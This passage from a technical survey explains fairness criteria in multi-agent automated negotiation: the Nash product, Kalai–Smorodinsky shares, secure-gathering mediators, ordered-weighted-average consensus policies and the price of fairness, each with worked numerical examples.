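A protocol can treat the parties equally while they negotiate, for example by giving them equal turns or keeping their numbers of contested wins equal. This doesn't guarantee that they gain equally. If the three parties drew lots for the right to choose the contract, they would have equal influence. But parties 1 and 2 would both choose A, so party 3 would get only one point two times out of three.

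*Consensus Policy Based Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and Klein, 2011) raises a similar objection to mediators that move a draft in a "fair" direction. The direction doesn't depend on how steeply each party's utility rises, so one party may gain much more than another from the same step.

A procedure can also divide burdens fairly. Fujita (2011), in *Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space*, describes a bidding protocol that evens out how much private information the agents reveal. At first, each agent bids only for regions worth more than a high threshold. If the mediator finds no overlap, agent i lowers its threshold by

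C × (S − Aᵢ) / S

where Aᵢ is the number of contracts whose utility agent i has revealed, S is the total for all the agents and C is a fixed step. If C is 100 and three agents have revealed 100, 300 and 600 contracts, their thresholds fall by 90, 70 and 40. The most secretive agent therefore has to become flexible fastest. In tests with three issues, the amounts that agents revealed differed much less than they did without this rule.

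### Sum, product, minimum and share

In the example, the sum picks A, the Nash product picks B and the rule of making the lowest utility as high as possible picks C. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. Each party should get the same share of the most it could hope for, which here is 10, 10 and 5 points. None of the three contracts gives equal shares, so the closest equivalent is to make the lowest share as high as possible:

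| Contract | Party 1's share | Party 2's share | Party 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 100% |

B and C tie at 60%. If the second-lowest share breaks the tie, B wins by 80% to 70%.

The sum and the lowest utility make sense only if a point means the same for every party. If party 3 multiplied all its utilities by ten, the sums for A, B and C would be 30, 47 and 63, so the sum would pick C instead of A. The lowest utilities would be 10, 8 and 6, so that rule would pick A instead of C. The Nash product would still pick B, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares would not change.

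This also affects which lies help a party. When the mediator maximises the lowest utility, a party can gain by understating its utilities instead of exaggerating them. If party 1 divided its utilities by ten, the lowest utilities would be 1, 0.9 and 0.7, and party 1 would get its joint favourite, A.

### Nash's argument for the product

Nash's case for the product in two-party bargaining rests on four premises:

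1. The agreement is Pareto-optimal.
2. If the parties are in symmetrical positions, they gain equally.
3. Changing the units or the zero point of a party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
4. Removing possible outcomes other than the agreed one doesn't change the agreement.

The argument also assumes that the set of possible outcomes is *convex*, meaning that if two combinations of utilities are possible, so is every combination on the straight line between them.

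To show how the premises lead to the Nash product, we can rescale the utilities, as premise 3 allows, so that each party gains 1 from the outcome with the highest product. No possible outcome then has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the points between it and (1, 1) possible too, and those close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the highest possible. All the outcomes therefore lie in the triangle of gains that add up to 2 or less. If the whole triangle were possible, premises 1 and 2 would select (1, 1), because the triangle is symmetrical. By premise 4, removing the outcomes that aren't possible doesn't change this choice, so the agreement is (1, 1), the outcome with the highest product.

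Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected premise 4. Suppose the parties discover a contract D worth 1, 1 and 10. None of the rules would pick it, but it doubles party 3's best possible result. Party 3's 3 points under B are now 30% of that best result, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switches to C, where the lowest share is 50%. B still has the highest Nash product. Mathematics can't settle whether the discovery of D gives party 3 a fair claim to more.

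The Nash product also rewards parties with good alternatives. If party 3 could get 2 points elsewhere, it would refuse A, and the product of the gains would be 72 for B and 126 for C. Rewarding good alternatives is plausible as a prediction of what bargainers will do, but less convincing as a standard of fairness, since party 3 may owe its alternative to luck.

### How linked issues create ties

With additive utilities, the set of outcomes is often close to convex. Suppose two firms settle ten independent yes/no issues, and each issue gives 1 point to one firm or the other. The possible outcomes, (10, 0), (9, 1) and so on to (0, 10), are evenly spaced along a straight line. The product of the two firms' utilities has a single peak at (5, 5).

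N-ary constraints can rule out every compromise between the parties' preferred contracts. Suppose three firms have to agree on ten linked specifications for a shared battery charger. Each firm has a complete design, which is worth 8 points to that firm and 2 to each of the others. A charger that mixes specifications from different designs doesn't work and is worth nothing to anyone. The only useful outcomes are (8, 2, 2), (2, 8, 2) and (2, 2, 8), each with a Nash product of 32. No contract gives the firms the average of these outcomes, (4, 4, 4), which would have a Nash product of 64.

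Contracts with very different outcomes can also tie. The utilities (16, 2, 2), (8, 4, 2) and (4, 4, 4) all have a product of 64, although their sums are 20, 14 and 12. Exact ties will be rare when utilities are finely graded, but near-ties cause a similar problem, because a small error in one constraint's weight can switch the agreement to a completely different contract.

Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010), in *A Secure and Fair Protocol that Addresses Weaknesses of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, conclude that the product can't serve as the gold standard in nonlinear negotiations. They point out that there can be several Nash solutions, all of them worse than other contracts in social welfare and fairness. With two parties, though, no single contract can beat a Nash solution on both. If s is the sum of the two gains and d is the difference between them, the product is

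(s² − d²) / 4

so a contract with a higher sum and a smaller difference would also have a higher product. With three or more parties this protection disappears, as an example below shows.

### Lotteries over contracts

If the three firms drew lots among their designs, each would expect (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 points, and the product of the expected gains would be 64. Nash's theory includes such lotteries, which make the set of expected utilities convex. Only one combination of utilities then has the highest product, because the midpoint between two tied combinations would have a higher product than either.

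Lotteries can also help when there is no tie. In the example with contracts A, B and C, drawing B with 59% probability and C with 41% gives expected gains of about 8.2, 7.2 and 3.8. Their product is 224, compared with 216 for B alone.

A lottery gives the parties fair chances but doesn't make the resulting contract fair. After the draw, two of the three firms have to build a charger worth 2 points to them, and they may try to reopen the talks. To prevent this, the parties would have to commit to the result before the draw, even though it might be a contract that one of them would otherwise refuse.

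Expected utility also has to reflect how the parties feel about risk. A firm that gives its own design 8 points and another's 2 has to be indifferent between an even chance of getting either design and the certainty of one worth 5 points. The points in a weighted constraint don't guarantee this, because the owner who supplies them is usually judging how good a contract is without considering gambles. It is simpler for firms that negotiate regularly to take turns using each other's designs.

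### The secure and fair mediator

Fujita and colleagues instead propose a two-step protocol. The mediator searches for the *Pareto front*, the set of all Pareto-optimal contracts, without learning any agent's utilities. It then picks the contract on the front with the best "approximated fairness", which measures how equally the total utility is divided among the agents.

The first step combines a nonlinear optimizer with a technique called Secure Gathering, which calculates the sum of the agents' utilities while concealing each one. A simple way to do this is to have several mediators and let each party split its utility into random numbers that add up to the true value. For contract A, the parties might send these numbers:

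| | Mediator 1 | Mediator 2 | Mediator 3 | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 14 | −7 | 3 | 10 |
| Party 2 | −2 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Party 3 | 6 | −9 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | −7 | 10 | 21 |

The mediators share only their totals, which add up to 21. Unless they pool the individual numbers, none of them can work out what the contract is worth to any one party. The protection is weaker for small groups. With two parties, anyone who knows the sum and one party's utility also knows the other's.

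A search for the highest sum can miss the fairest contract. Suppose the firms in the charger example find a compromise design worth 3 points to each firm. It is Pareto-optimal, because every other design leaves some firm with 2. But its sum is only 9, while each of the other designs has a sum of 12. Giving the firms different weights doesn't help, because at least one of the three original designs always has a higher weighted sum than the compromise. A mediator therefore has to collect contracts from the whole Pareto front to compare their fairness.

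Finding fair agreements takes a lot of computation and communication. Ramezani and Endriss show in *Nash Social Welfare in Multiagent Resource Allocation* that finding even one allocation of goods with the highest Nash product is NP-hard for several ways of describing preferences. Secure Gathering adds messages for every contract the mediators consider. If ten parties each send a number to three mediators, checking a million contracts takes 30 million messages. In related work on secure protocols, Fujita reduced this work by having agents first vote on changes to a draft. The mediators then used Secure Gathering only to search near the resulting draft.

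Fujita and colleagues compared their secure and fair protocol with earlier nonlinear protocols and with a search for the highest Nash product, using measures that included social welfare, variance and the failure rate. They report that their protocol found agreements that maximized fairness and social welfare, and that it produced better outcomes than the earlier protocols and handled large problems better.

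This result must depend on the test cases. In the example at the start of this section, no protocol could maximize both the sum and equality, because A has the highest sum and C the most equal division. The two goals are compatible only when some contract is good for everyone.

Equality is also an incomplete standard of fairness. A fourth contract worth 5.1 to each party would be Pareto-optimal and perfectly equal, but choosing it over C would give party 3 only 0.1 more points and the other two parties 2.8 fewer between them. A contract can also have a lower variance and still be worse for the worst-off party. For example, (10, 9, 2) has a higher sum than (12, 4, 4), 21 against 20, and a lower variance, 12.7 against 14.2, but its lowest utility is 2 rather than 4. The Nash product is higher for (12, 4, 4), at 192 against 180.

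Later work still uses the Nash product. Meng, Li and Qu (2016) designed a two-party protocol that also hides the agents' utilities while searching for Pareto-optimal contracts, and they found in experiments that using the Nash product helped.

### Satisfying "most" or "all" of the parties

Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and Klein let whoever sets up the negotiation describe the goal in words, such as "most agents must be satisfied". They call such a goal a *consensus policy*. De la Hoz and colleagues published on the same approach in 2011.

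The mediator starts from a random contract and proposes it together with several neighbours. With two issues there are four neighbours, which raise or lower one issue by a fixed step. Each agent rates every contract from 0 to 1. For each contract, the mediator sorts the ratings from highest to lowest and calculates an *ordered weighted average*, in which the weights belong to positions in the ranking and not to particular agents. With m agents, one family of policies gives position t the weight

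w_t = (t/m)ᵖ − ((t − 1)/m)ᵖ

When p is 1, this is an ordinary average. A higher p gives more weight to the least satisfied agents, and a p close to 0 gives almost all the weight to the most satisfied one. The *value of individual disapproval*, p/(p + 1), measures how much power a single agent has to block a contract. It is 0 if satisfying any one agent is enough and 1 if the contract has to satisfy them all.

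For contracts A, B and C, still rated in points for simplicity, three values of p pick three different contracts:

| p | Individual disapproval | Weights, highest to lowest | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.19, 0.35, 0.46 | 5.90 | 5.91 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.04, 0.26, 0.70 | 3.67 | 4.52 | 5.33 |

If a neighbour has the best average, the mediator usually moves there and doubles the step. If the current contract has the best average, the mediator stays there and halves the step. The choice is partly random, especially early on and when no contract has much support, which helps the search escape local optima.

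The experiments had seven agents and two issues, with 100 negotiations for each policy. In one scenario, four agents wanted similar contracts, two others wanted something quite different and the seventh disagreed with everyone. The researchers compared five policies with a mediator that maximized the sum. The most satisfied agent nearly always had a utility of about 0.7 under that mediator, and of 1 under the policy of satisfying any one agent. As the policies gave more weight to dissatisfied agents, the most satisfied agent got less and larger groups of agents did better. The pattern was the same when each agent's utility function had two randomly placed peaks.

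These results show that the mediator can follow the policy it is given, but not that the policies work better than maximizing the sum, because the mediator that maximized the sum also searched without randomness. The policy with p = 1 is also meant to maximize the sum but uses the random search, so comparing it with that mediator would show how much of the difference came from the search method. The experiments also assumed that the ratings were honest.

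A policy that satisfies "most" parties may be unfair to the rest. If two of the three parties must be satisfied, the mediator looks only at the second-highest rating for each option and picks A, which leaves party 3 with 1 point. *Trends in Multiagent Negotiation* suggests using consensus policies to form consortia at events where firms look for partners. This use is suitable because a firm that dislikes the terms can presumably stay out.

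At the other extreme, requiring that every agent be satisfied can leave the mediator unable to rank contracts. If every contract has zero utility for at least one agent, the lowest utility and the Nash product are both 0 for every contract. The strictest policy in the experiments had a value of 0.95, which gives about 95% of the weight to the least satisfied of the seven agents. The remaining 5% still lets the mediator distinguish a contract that pleases four agents from one that pleases none.

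### What fairness costs in total utility

The *price of fairness* is the share of the highest possible sum that the parties give up by following another rule. In the example, they lose 1 point out of 21, or about 5%, by choosing B, and 14% by choosing C. In the original bicycle example, they lose 10 points out of 205, also about 5%, by maximizing the Nash product.

The price can be much higher. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis proved upper limits in 2011 for convex sets of outcomes in which every party has the same best possible result:

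| Parties | Nash product | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |

Without convexity, these limits don't hold. Suppose the only two contracts are worth (100, 100, 1) and (2, 2, 100) to three parties. The rule that maximizes the lowest utility selects the second, and the sum falls from 201 to 104, a loss of 48%. A nearly even lottery between the two would give every party an expected utility of about 51 and reduce the loss to 24%, which is within the limit for three parties. Lotteries can therefore reduce the total utility lost to fairness, as well as break ties.

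There is little experimental evidence on how much total utility is lost for the sake of fairness in negotiations with linked issues. The consensus-policy experiments report how utility was distributed among the agents, but not the total. The best available figure comes from Fujita's tests of falling thresholds, where the optimality rate was at most about 0.1 lower than without them. Fujita explains that when thresholds fall in small steps, the negotiation can miss contracts with high total utility if some agents get very little from them.

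In the earlier example, if all three parties start with a threshold of 10 and lower it by 1 point at a time, they all accept C at 5, and the talks end before anyone considers B or A. If they lower the threshold straight from 10 to 3, B and C are both acceptable, and the mediator picks B for its higher sum. If they lower it straight to 1, the mediator picks A. The step size can therefore determine how the parties divide the gains.

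### Who chooses the criterion

In most of this research, the protocol designer chooses the criterion, rather than the parties. For example, Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues (2009), in *Constraint and Bid Quality Factor for Bidding and Deal Identification*, judged contracts by the Nash product instead of the sum that Ito and colleagues had used.

The parties could choose the rule themselves, but if they already know their utilities, each will choose the rule that favours it. In the example, parties 1 and 2 would vote to maximise the sum of utilities, and party 3 would vote to maximise the lowest utility.

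Parties may find it easier to agree before they know which position they will be in. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being any of the parties would want the highest average utility, and therefore the highest sum. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing the basic rules of a society without knowing their own position should protect the worst-off position. Harsanyi's reasoning suits firms that negotiate many small contracts in varying roles, because their gains and losses will tend to even out. It suits a single large contract less well, since a party that does badly may never get a chance to make up the loss.

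Describing the criterion in words makes it easier for non-specialists to take part in the choice, but they would still need to see how the mediator turns the words into weights. "Most parties should be satisfied" could reasonably mean p = 1.5 or p = 3, and party 3 gets 3 points under one reading and 5 under the other.
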